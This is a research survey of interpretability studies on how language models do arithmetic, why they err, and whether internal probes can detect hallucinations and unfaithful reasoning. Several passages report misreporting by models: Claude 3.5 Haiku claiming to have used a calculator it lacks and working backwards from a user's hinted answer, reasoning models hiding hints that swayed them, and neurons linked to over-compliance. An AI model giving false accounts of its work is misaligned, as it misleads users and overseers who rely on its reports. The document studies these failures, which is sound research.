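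These percentages measure different things, so they cannot decide between the accounts. The 96% shows that the researchers found the right components, and it doesn't depend on what those components do. The 91% depends on heuristic types they defined after looking at the neurons, and they counted a neuron as a match if its overlap with the expected pattern exceeded 60%. For the helix account, Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines two angles into one. The helix for the sum also had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B, and the helix did worse than a generic summary of the activations on three of five other tasks, including multiplication by 1.5.

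### Can both accounts be right?

The two accounts are at least partly compatible, because one describes single neurons and the other describes what many neurons represent together. A neuron that responds whenever a sum ends in 5 implements a heuristic, but its response also repeats every ten numbers, like the position of a point moving around a circle.

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B uses its ordinary base-10 addition to answer questions such as which month is six months after August. The model first computes 6 + 8 = 14, then converts 14 into February. In layer 18, the same 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the layer's total, contribute to addition with months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. These neurons form separate clusters, and each cluster computes the sum on a circle with a particular period. Probes trained on plain addition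 could also steer the model's answers about months and weekdays, but only after the researchers made the circles ten times larger than normal.

Nikankin and colleagues still regard periodic features as only part of a more complex mechanism, and the evidence that models compute with them has limits. In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for shapes representing quantities such as a carry or the last digit of the answer in the activations of the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. The best-supported shapes were refinements of the helix, but 81% of the shapes seemed to come from a related quantity. For example, the last digit of a product depends entirely on the product of the two last digits, so a probe for the last digit can succeed by detecting that product instead. Only 46 of 1,330 combinations of model, task, layer, quantity and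 data treatment passed all four tests, the last of which required that removing the shape change the output.

How a model does arithmetic may also depend on how it splits numbers into tokens. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that in models trained on addition from scratch, the tokeniser determines whether periodic structure appears. Sums that span several tokens force it to appear, while sums that fit in one token allow several solutions. Both main accounts come from models that treat the numbers involved as single tokens, so they don't necessarily apply to models that read digit by digit. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

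### Right answers inside wrong ones

Feucht and colleagues' months task offers a clear case of failed computation. Llama 3.1 8B answers incorrectly when asked which month is twenty months after October. The correct answer is June, the sixth month, because 10 + 20 = 30 and 30 − 24 = 6. When they copied the activations from prompts like this one into a plain addition prompt, the model wrote the correct sum, such as 30, in 63% of tests. In those cases, it had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month.

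Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested whether a model represents the correct answer internally even when it gets an addition problem wrong. They gave the chat version of Gemma 2 2B three-digit sums such as 327 + 471 and trained probes on its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. In the last layers, probes identified the first digit of the true sum with over 90% accuracy. Because about half of the model's answers in the sample were wrong, a probe that copied those answers would have scored about 50%.

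The probes might have done the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues tested this by training probes on layer 5, where the digits of both numbers could already be read with 88 to 100% accuracy. If probes could add, they should also have found the sum there, but only probes on deeper layers found it. Sun and colleagues tentatively conclude that the model holds partial and noisy information about the right answer and doesn't fully use it.

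Probes that predicted whether the model's answer was correct mostly exceeded 90% accuracy, and some approached 95%. Sun and colleagues then had the model solve word problems that required only addition and write each step as an equation. Without retraining, the probes were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as good as probes trained on them. But when a probe flagged a step and a follow-up prompt asked the model to redo it, the model corrected at most 12% of the wrong steps. The model was small and the task narrow, but the team reports consistent results for subtraction and for Phi-3.

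### Carrying as a noisy threshold

Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, propose a specific way in which the right ingredients can lead to a wrong digit. They gave Qwen3-4B 10,000 problems that each required adding three ten-digit numbers. A model writes such an answer from left to right, so it must decide what to carry into a column before it has written the columns to the right. Wen and colleagues suggest that it estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential:

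Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

Here *r*₁ is the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, *r*₂ the sum in the one after that, and so on. If the next two columns add up to 14 and 11 and the rest are zero, Φ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the correct carry is the whole-number part, 1. A small error in the model's estimate of Φ changes the carry only when Φ is near a whole number. Estimating 1.51 as 1.56 still gives a carry of 1, but estimating 0.98 as 1.01 gives a carry of 1 when it should be 0.

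With normally distributed noise of size σ, the probability of such an error is:

P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ)

δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, and *Q*(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *x*. Wen and colleagues estimated σ at about 0.05. The formula then gives an error rate of about 34% at Φ = 0.98, 2% at 0.90 and practically zero at 0.50. The real errors followed this pattern closely, with peaks near whole numbers (*R*² = 0.80).

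Probes on the last layer predicted the digit the model was about to write with 98.8% accuracy and the correct digit with 94.9%. The probe for whether the model was right reached only 82.4%. Wen and colleagues infer that the model has "no sharp error flag" and that ambiguity instead increases gradually as the carry potential nears a threshold.

They then calculated each digit from two probe readings, one for the column sum and one for the carry potential, and replaced the model's digit when it was inconsistent with those readings. This method was 86.7% accurate. Using the true carry raised accuracy to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%, so most of the remaining errors came from the carry. Correcting one step repaired many answers, as one would expect if the errors were failures of computation.

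*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) instead attributes errors to models' inability to direct attention precisely among many similar tokens. Its formula matched the observed error rates in several cases, including some in which the prompt spelled out the algorithm. Errors in those cases are also failures of computation, since the model had been given the procedure.

### Computing a sum without using it as a check

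A model that can compute a sum may not use this ability to check one. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families. Each test paired a right and a wrong solution to a word problem that required adding two one-digit numbers, and a model passed only if it judged both correctly.

When a solution contained a mismatch, such as "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", the models judged 61 to 99% of the pairs correctly. When the wrong number appeared in both places, so that Jane had 16 apples, Qwen-2.5-1.5B got only 12% right, and the other three models also had significant difficulty. All four models gave the correct sum every time they were asked for it.

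Bertolazzi and colleagues found attention heads in the lower and middle layers that compare the digits in the two places where a result appears. These heads respond to whether the numbers agree, not whether they are correct. The correct sum could be read only from higher layers. In a transformer, a middle layer has no access to what a higher layer computed at an earlier token, so the heads compare the numbers without the correct sum. When the researchers copied the activation from layer 22 back into layer 1, Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy on errors repeated in both places rose by about 81 percentage points.

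This helps explain how a probe can detect errors that the model misses. The probe reads the late layers, where information about the right answer is available, while the model's own check happens in earlier layers. Larger models may check their work differently, especially if they write out the calculation again.

### Long sums in recent models

Older error rates, such as GPT-J's 19.5% on two-digit addition, are now mainly of historical interest because Llama 3.1 8B got 98% of the same problems right. Researchers now use much longer numbers to find errors in stronger models.

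In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several other models to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and write only the answer. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Two kinds of error accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's:

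- In a misalignment error, the model shifts one number sideways. For 555555 + 123456, it might add 5555550 and 123456 and start its answer with 567900 instead of 679011. This was the main problem for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
- In a close carry error, the model carries a one when a column adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. This was the main problem for Claude Opus 4.1.

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, so a longer sum could be easier than a shorter one. Its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits, and a leftover group of one or two digits probably makes the numbers harder to line up. Familiarity with the numbers would not produce this pattern.

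Wen and colleagues' account predicts the close carry errors, because a column that adds up to 9 or 10 puts the carry potential close to 1. Bie and colleagues also found that such errors occur largely independently of each other. If a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it solves a sum containing *n* close carries correctly with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About 19% of columns in a random sum are close carries, so a 100-digit sum has around 19. Even with a 1% error rate on each, the model would get only about 83% of such sums right (0.99¹⁹ ≈ 0.83).

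Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to do the addition. Its remaining errors occurred when it didn't run code or when it miscopied the result.

Newer models have since replaced all of these. *Close enough?* (October 2026) notes that commercial models have improved at arithmetic and often use tools for larger calculations. It still describes language models as notoriously unreliable at arithmetic, even though they have produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes problem. Success in advanced mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how well a model adds without a tool.

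### Could a model sense which sums it can do?

The entity-recognition explanation could still apply to a model's decision to attempt a sum. The model might learn in training which kinds of problem it usually gets right. A signal that it can solve a problem would then suppress the can't-answer features, as recognising a familiar name does, or suppress the decision to use a tool. A wrong answer would have two causes, a failed computation and a signal that wrongly let the model attempt it.

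Anthropic's example of Haiku playing a preschool student hints that abstention features can affect how a model responds to mathematical questions. But in that example the role triggered the features, not an estimate of what the model could compute.

None of the arithmetic studies above tested for such a signal. Sun and colleagues' results suggest that, among sums of similar difficulty, information about a coming error appears only as the model works out the answer. Their probes were near chance in the early layers, and in written reasoning they remained near chance until about layer 15 of 26, which would be late for a decision about whether to attempt an answer. However, all the isolated sums had three digits, so the probes could not have used an early signal based on the length of the numbers, which would have been the same for every sum.

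An experiment could vary a sum's length and its number of close carries separately, and let the model answer, abstain or call a calculator. Researchers would look for activity early in the prompt that predicts whether the model can do the sum unaided, then change that activity within its natural range. If the activity controls whether the model attempts the sum, lowering it should make the model abstain or use the calculator more often, without changing its accuracy when forced to answer. Cases like those in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had access to Python but did the sum itself would be a good place to start.

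## Does confabulated reasoning need a different explanation?

Confabulated reasoning mostly does need a different explanation. In the cases researchers have traced, the model wrote a step because the format required one or because the step led to an answer the user had suggested, not because it mistook an unfamiliar name for a familiar one. These cases may still resemble invented facts, because in both the model has already committed to answering and fills a gap with something plausible.

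Written reasoning can go wrong in several ways that are easy to confuse:

- A wrong step is false, but the model may really have used it. If a model writes 7 × 8 = 54 and builds its answer on 54, the reasoning is mistaken but not confabulated.
- A step may play no part in reaching the answer, whether or not it is true. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to find the perimeter without mentioning a correction.
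- A false account of method misdescribes how the model got its answer, for example by mentioning a calculator that it doesn't have.

### Three calculations in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced one step of Haiku's written reasoning in each of three short maths problems. The first required the square root of 0.64. Features for the square root of 64 were active and led to the answer, so Haiku had performed the calculation it wrote down. When the researchers varied the user's suggested answer, Haiku sometimes second-guessed itself, but it always computed the square root of 64 as 8 and ended with the right answer.

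The second problem required cos(23423), which Haiku cannot compute directly. Haiku wrote that it had used a calculator, but the attribution graph contained no sign of a calculation, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model was probably guessing.

In the third problem, the user also said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying the cosine by 5, and Haiku gave the cosine as 0.8, which makes the product exactly 4. In the graph, features for the suggested 4 and for the coming multiplication by 5 fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which promoted a number starting with 8. Haiku had worked backwards from the user's answer to find a cosine that would produce it.

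The interventions are better evidence than the answer of 0.8 itself, which a real calculation could also have produced. With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, which rounds to 0.8 at one decimal place. Inhibiting the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved Haiku's response away from 0.8. When Lindsey and colleagues changed the suggested answer, Haiku consistently wrote steps that led to the new one, whereas a real calculation of the cosine would not depend on what the user had said.

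They report no such check for the cosine problem without a hint. The conclusion that Haiku guessed rests on a missing pathway, and an attribution graph shows only part of the computation. The method also takes attention patterns as given instead of explaining them. Anthropic's summary reports "no evidence at all" of the calculation, but Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out one they couldn't see. For example, Haiku might favour values near 1 and −1, because the cosines of random angles cluster there. (About 29% of them are above 0.9 or below −0.9.)

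A simple test would be to ask Haiku for the cosines of many large numbers. If its answers matched the true values no better than they matched a shuffled list of those values, it would be guessing, no matter how incomplete the graph is. The claim about the calculator is false either way, because Haiku had no access to one.

Because the method does not explain attention, it also can't show why Haiku used the user's answer in the hinted problem.

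### Carrying the one

Haiku also misdescribed a calculation that it got right. Asked for 36 + 59 in one word, it answered 95. When the user asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Lindsey and colleagues traced the answer and found the same features as when Haiku was given the sum alone. Some roughly estimated the total, while others looked up the last digit. Haiku's account was partly right, because it did combine the 6 and the 9, but the traced pathway got the tens digit from the estimate rather than by carrying the 1.

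Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training data, but learns to do arithmetic in a different way. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) argues more generally that a model explains its answer in a separate, later computation, which starts from the answer and is not guaranteed to use whatever produced it. The published graph for Haiku covers only how the model produced its answer, 95, so how it produced the explanation is unknown.

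Models may also learn to do a task before they learn to describe what they are doing. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), a model's decisions early in training correlated with the correct ones at 0.82, but its descriptions correlated with its own decisions at only 0.25. Later in training, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself. So a model doesn't have to give a false account of its method, at least on a narrow task.

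### What these cases share with invented facts

These prompts contain no person or work for Haiku to recognise, so they have no equivalent of Michael Batkin or Andrej Karpathy. Familiarity also cannot explain how Haiku got 0.8 from a suggested answer of 4, which required division. Claim 4 requires a missing fact, so it does not apply to the addition problem, where Haiku correctly answered 95.

The best argument that the two kinds of error have something in common is based on what happens after the model decides to answer. Anthropic says that when a model hallucinates about a recognised name, it has decided that it needs to answer and then generates a plausible response. Haiku similarly needed a value for the cosine to continue its worked solution, and it supplied one.

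A looser kind of familiarity might also contribute. Cosines and explanations of addition are both familiar topics, which could make a model treat both requests as ones it can handle. In both cases, the accurate reply would have been a form of abstention, such as Haiku saying that it cannot compute the cosine without a calculator or that it doesn't know how it added the numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues do not report whether the can't-answer features were active in these problems. One could amplify those features just before Haiku writes the cosine and see whether it instead writes that it can't compute the value. Even if it did, the result would explain only why Haiku gave a number at all, not why it chose one that fitted the hint.

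A model can also write a false step in a calculation it is able to do. *CRoS* (2026) reports on a model that solved a problem correctly on its own but gave a wrong answer when the prompt's metadata contained that answer. In its working, the model wrote that 15 × 0.25 × 0.0625 equals 0.24609375, the planted answer, instead of 0.234375. This looks much like Haiku's backwards reasoning, except that this model was able to get the right answer.

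### Hints in models trained to reason

Anthropic asked reasoning models the same questions with and without a hint to test whether they mention the hint when it influences them. According to VentureBeat, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training an earlier snapshot of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with rewards for correct answers raised the rate substantially at first, but it levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 20% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

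Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) looked for contradictions without them, such as answering "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" The paper attributes these to a bias towards "yes" or "no" that the model then justifies. The rate was 7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. These rates can't be compared directly with those for hints, which cover only cases where a hint changed the answer. Together, the two sets of results suggest that reasoning models rarely contradict themselves in this way but still often leave out what influenced them.

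The text of a response can't show by itself how a hint affected the answer. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) therefore trained probes on Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and called a response motivated if the model switched to the hinted option. They excluded responses that mentioned the hint.

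The probes could partly predict motivated responses (AUROC 0.65 to 0.82) before the model had written any of the reasoning that supposedly led to them. Probes applied after the reasoning did better than GPT-5-nano, which had read the whole text.

These probes may partly detect missing knowledge, because a model without a firm answer should be easier to sway with a hint. If so, missing knowledge would contribute indirectly to confabulated reasoning. Mirtaheri and Belkin did not establish which features the probes use or whether those features cause the switch.

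### Steps written after the answer is settled

A reasoning model may also keep writing after it has settled on an answer. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They tried to predict the final answer at successive points in the reasoning by applying a probe to the activations, by making the model answer immediately, and by having another model read the text so far.

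On MMLU, where most questions call for recall, the first two methods could often identify the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it. On the harder GPQA questions, all three methods improved at more similar rates. For DeepSeek-R1, the probe's and the reader's rates of improvement differed by an average of 0.417 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the differences were 0.435 and 0.227. So the reasoning on MMLU often has the opposite cause from a hallucination in claim 4, because the model already has the fact and writes as if it were still working it out.

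Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located the step at which the answer forms. They cut the reasoning off after each sentence *i*, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence *p*ᵢ. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest increase:

i* = the i that maximises pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

If the confidence after four successive sentences is 0.30, 0.34, 0.91 and 0.92, the boundary is the third sentence, where confidence jumps. Gemma-4-26B typically reached this boundary after 13 to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the dataset, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68%. The sample left out problems the models could solve without reasoning, so the early steps did matter.

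To check this, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition maths problems. The table shows how often the final answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers changed | Changed before the boundary | Changed after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the later steps have little to no influence, even when the model appears to be rechecking its work. This conclusion is reasonable for the original text, but when half of the later numbers were changed, 28% of the answers changed too. The model was evidently still using those steps, even if they normally just confirmed the answer it had already reached.

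Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, inserted one wrong step into reasoning that had led to a correct answer, then had the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The type of wrong step differed between the tests, but when Jia and Mu changed only numbers, the rate still rose from 3.9% on the school problems to 64.5% on harder arithmetic. Written steps therefore seem to matter most when the model can't easily reach the answer without them.

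As with familiarity, detecting the behaviour was easier than controlling it. Jia and Mu's probes could predict whether the model would follow the wrong step, but steering along a single probe direction had no effect. Steering along eight directions changed the outcome in only about a quarter of the cases where the model had followed the wrong step.

A model can learn to write reasoning steps it doesn't need even when its training involves no entities. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers to solve arithmetic expressions step by step from examples that contained errors. Below a certain error rate, the models learned to follow the steps. Above that rate, they first followed the steps but shifted to skipping them as training continued. A model may learn to depend less on written steps when they are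 unreliable, which explains the unneeded steps more directly than mistaken familiarity does.

### Does the signal to abstain survive long reasoning?

No experiment appears to have followed known-entity features through a long chain of reasoning. The closest evidence about names is *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), which tested models on more than 60,000 invented terms and entities. Six models treated these as real 16.2% of the time when asked directly whether they existed, and 33.4% of the time when asked what they meant. In other tests on parts of the benchmark, reasoning models often abstained no more than smaller general-purpose models. Jung and Gonen did not examine activations, so a familiarity signal may have been present but unused.

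There is more evidence about problems with missing information, where the signal seems to become clearer as the model reasons. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, probes on five reasoning models became steadily better at telling unanswerable maths problems from answerable ones, and most were over 80% accurate by the end of the reasoning. But the models abstained on only 17 to 54% of the unanswerable problems. Some models had written by the end that information was missing, so the probes may partly have detected those statements.

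The researchers then monitored this signal and prompted the model to abstain when the signal was strong. The weakest model, a Llama 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, raised its abstention rate from 17% to 61%, while its accuracy on answerable problems fell by only one percentage point. The signal was therefore informative enough to guide abstention, although the model rarely used it on its own.

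Longer reasoning can also make abstention less likely. In *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), models correctly identified questions with no determinate answer on 77.1% of trials when answering directly, but on 62.1% when told to reason at the greatest length. Accuracy on questions that did have an answer barely changed. The drop fits Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that reasoning training reduces abstention, but it doesn't show whether the internal signal weakened or the model overrode it.

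A model's final answer can look certain even when its earlier reasoning showed uncertainty. *When Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested models that take images as well as text, and found that uncertainty during the reasoning predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.786. Uncertainty in the final answer scored below chance, so the models tended to be more certain when they were wrong. The paper cautions that such results may partly depend on which way the model answered.

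A signal can also become unreadable partway through the reasoning and readable again later. At layer 20 of Qwen3-8B, Mirtaheri and Belkin could read which option the user had hinted at, with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, near-chance accuracy in the middle and 95% by the end. The model still had access to the information, because attention can retrieve it from the prompt at any time. A familiarity signal could behave the same way, so a probe that found nothing halfway through would not show that the model had stopped registering a name as unfamiliar.

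Whether a model abstains may depend more on when it judges a problem's answerability than on how strongly it detects that information is missing. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models with rewards for abstaining when a problem lacked information. After training, the written reasoning of a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters identified the missing information in 77.8% of such problems, but the model abstained on only 63.6%. The other model's figures were 64.7% and 52.7%. Gu and colleagues then trained the models to judge whether a problem was answerable before trying to solve it, and to stop if it was not. With this training, the models abstained on nearly all the problems where they had identified missing information.

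## Does one internal signal mark every kind of hallucination?

Nobody has found an internal signal that marks every kind of hallucination. Some detectors trained on one kind of error also work on another. For example, probes trained on invented names and dates can detect wrong answers to maths problems. Other detectors fail on a new set of questions even when the kind of error is the same. Very few of the experiments test whether different errors have the same cause.

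### What a transfer test can show

In a transfer test, researchers train a detector on one kind of error and apply it unchanged to another. They might train a probe to recognise invented dates in biographies, then use it on solutions to equations. If it scores well above chance, the two kinds of error have something in common inside the model.

That common element may not be the mechanism that causes the errors. Never having learned a birthplace and carrying a digit wrongly may both leave a model uncertain about its output, and a probe that detects this uncertainty would flag both errors. Researchers can check for this by comparing the probe with simple measures of uncertainty, or by testing it only on answers the model gave with similar confidence. A more convincing test is to change the signal and see whether both kinds of error become rarer.

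If a detector fails on a new kind of error, the mechanisms may differ, or the detector may have learned a quirk of its training data, such as the format of the questions. Training a probe directly on the new errors shows whether there was anything to detect. It also helps to test the original detector on a second dataset with the kind of error it was trained on. If it fails there too, its failure on the new kind is little evidence that the mechanisms differ. The comparison should use AUROC where possible, because activations can shift between datasets, making a threshold chosen on one unsuitable for another.

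### From invented entities to mathematics

The best evidence for a general signal comes from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*. Obeso and colleagues had models write long factual answers, then used Claude 4 Sonnet with web search to label the names, dates and citations as supported or not. They trained linear probes on these labels and on answers to short trivia questions. They also trained LoRA probes, which include small trainable additions to the model's weights.

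They then tested the probes on 500 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. They scored each solution by its highest-scoring token, because the solutions contain no separate entities. The table shows how well each method separated wrong final answers from right ones, measured by AUROC.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.845 | 0.864 |
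| LoRA probe | 0.885 | 0.875 |
| Semantic entropy (disagreement between sampled answers) | 0.852 | 0.793 |
| Token entropy | 0.782 | 0.689 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the chosen tokens were) | 0.714 | 0.780 |

The probes transfer, but in the 8B model the linear probe does no better than semantic entropy, so it may mostly be detecting uncertainty. The 70B model gives stronger evidence that the probes detect something more specific than uncertainty, because both beat every measure of uncertainty by at least 0.07.

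Length is another possible confound. A longer solution has more chances to contain a high-scoring token, and harder problems usually need longer solutions. Token entropy and perplexity had the same advantage but did worse, so length is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Even perfect transfer would not show that the familiarity signal covers arithmetic. In claim 4, the name in the question is familiar when the model hallucinates, so a probe that flags the invented answer must be responding to something other than the familiarity of that name. Obeso and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't target false relationships between real things, such as crediting Karpathy with a famous paper he didn't write.

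The probes' AUROC typically fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 on text from other models. Every probe did better on text from smaller models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest that larger models may produce correct facts that the probe's own model hasn't learned. If so, the probe's output depends partly on whether the text matches what its own model has learned.

### A few neurons that predict false answers

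Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, looked for individual MLP neurons associated with hallucination in six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They selected the neurons as follows:

1. They sampled ten answers to each question from TriviaQA, a general-knowledge set. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without abstaining.
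2. They measured each neuron's share of its layer's output at the answer tokens and elsewhere in the response, using the same kind of measure that Chen and colleagues applied to citations.
3. They trained a classifier to pick out the answer tokens of false responses, with an L1 penalty on its weights *θ*:

prediction error + λ Σⱼ |θⱼ|

The penalty shrinks the weights, and most become exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-neurons. These made up at most 0.35 in every thousand neurons, and Llama 3.1 8B had only about nine.

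The table shows the range of accuracy across the six models. The control classifiers used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Test questions | H-neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 70–84% | 56–68% |
| NQ-Open (web searches) | 63–72% | 53–60% |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 66–76% | 53–67% |
| Invented entities | 43–97% | 51–81% |

The neurons also mark hallucinations on other factual questions. The results for invented entities are harder to interpret because the right response is to decline to answer, so a classifier could do well just by recognising abstentions. That might be why random neurons reached 81% in Mistral-7B. The 43% in Llama 3.1 8B could reflect a misplaced threshold, which would lower accuracy but not AUROC.

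Gao and colleagues then multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. Higher factors generally made the models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading documents, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. On average, the rates of these behaviours rose by about 2 to 3 percentage points per unit of the factor, though they sometimes fell as the factor increased. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of truth or safety.

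Over-compliance is a different candidate for a shared mechanism. It could explain why a model answers when it lacks the fact, whether or not the question contains a familiar name. But these four tests measured compliance rather than how often the model gave false answers to ordinary factual questions.

### Re-examining the neurons

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and its medical version, MedGemma 4B. The neurons again predicted errors. In Gemma, four to nine neurons predicted them with an AUROC of 0.811 on TriviaQA, 0.974 on BioASQ and 0.628 on NQ-Open. These scores may partly reflect abstention, because the study counted explicit refusals as wrong answers and labelled a question as hallucinated if all ten answers were wrong.

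They then tested whether the chosen neurons were special. When two neurons always rise and fall together, an L1 penalty can give all the weight to either one, so the choice is arbitrary. In Gemma, 19 of the 22 neurons selected across the three datasets had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that the method had left out. When the researchers refitted the classifier on resampled versions of the same data, the selected sets overlapped by only 45 to 69% on average. (This is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either.)

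The BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers had no neurons in common, but the BioASQ classifier still detected errors on NQ-Open with an AUROC of 0.646, and the NQ-Open classifier detected errors on BioASQ with an AUROC of 0.809. Different neurons can therefore carry much the same information.

The evidence that these neurons cause hallucinations is weak. Switching them off in Gemma lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. Cavus and colleagues report that the first drop is statistically significant and supports a causal role. But if the neurons caused false answers, switching them off should have made the model more accurate or more likely to abstain. Abstentions counted as errors, so the lower accuracy could reflect more abstentions or more false answers.

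*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) used a similar method to test more distant transfers, between trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and code, in five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The classifiers averaged an AUROC of 0.783 on the subject they were trained on and 0.563 on the others. Those trained on trivia scored 0.51 on code and between 0.58 and 0.63 on the remaining subjects.

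Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination involves different neurons in different domains. However, some of the errors they count are not hallucinations in the usual sense. In the finance task, the model has to identify the sentiment of a sentence, and in the code task, it has to decide whether a program has a security flaw.

The format of the answers could also explain some of the pattern. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 and 0.722). Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to similar reasoning, but both tests are also multiple-choice. The code classifier for Nemotron-Mini-4B scored 0.210 on moral judgement, which means it usually rated correct answers as more likely to be wrong than actual errors. This could happen if most mistakes were a wrong "yes" on one task and a wrong "no" on the other, and the classifier had learned to recognise "yes" rather than errors. Some comparisons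 also used as few as 26 test answers.

Switching off the neurons changed the hallucination rate by only about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

### When detectors learn the dataset

A more basic problem is that a detector can score well without detecting hallucinations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) showed this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses based on supplied documents. The responses answer questions, summarise news or describe businesses from structured data.

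Dubanowska and colleagues built a naive classifier that flags every business description and nothing else. Their published results imply that about 82% of the Llama-2 7B business descriptions in the test set contained a hallucination, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries. If the three groups are equally large, 54% of all hallucinated responses are business descriptions, while 88% of the sound responses are not. For a yes-or-no classifier, AUROC is the average of these two shares:

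(0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71

ReDeEP, the detector that had reported the best results on RAGTruth, scored 0.73 to 0.75, but its token-level version scored only 0.40 to 0.64 within single tasks. A linear probe could also identify the business descriptions perfectly from Llama-2 7B's activations, so a detector trained on all three tasks could easily learn to recognise the task instead of the error.

Dubanowska and colleagues then applied five detectors tuned or trained on RAGTruth to SQuAD, where models answer questions about Wikipedia passages. For Llama-2 7B, the AUROCs were between 0.48 and 0.55. Detectors trained only on RAGTruth's question-answering task did no better, although SQuAD's task is very similar. These results look more like a failure to learn a general signal than evidence of separate mechanisms. Hallucinations on SQuAD were also harder to detect, since three of the methods reached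 only 0.66 to 0.69 even when trained on SQuAD itself.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports better results for detectors trained on RAGTruth. Its probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on the question-answering part of HaluEval, another hallucination benchmark, but did worse on dialogue and summarisation. On RAGTruth itself, the probe's score fell only from 0.894 to 0.859 when each task was scored separately and the results averaged, which removes any benefit from telling the tasks apart.

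The signal can depend as much on who wrote the text as on what is wrong with it. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) mainly gave models pairs of ready-made true and false responses. Probes trained on such pairs averaged 0.952 across three models and three datasets, while response length alone gave at most 0.61. But the difference-of-averages directions for different datasets had a cosine similarity of only about 0.12.

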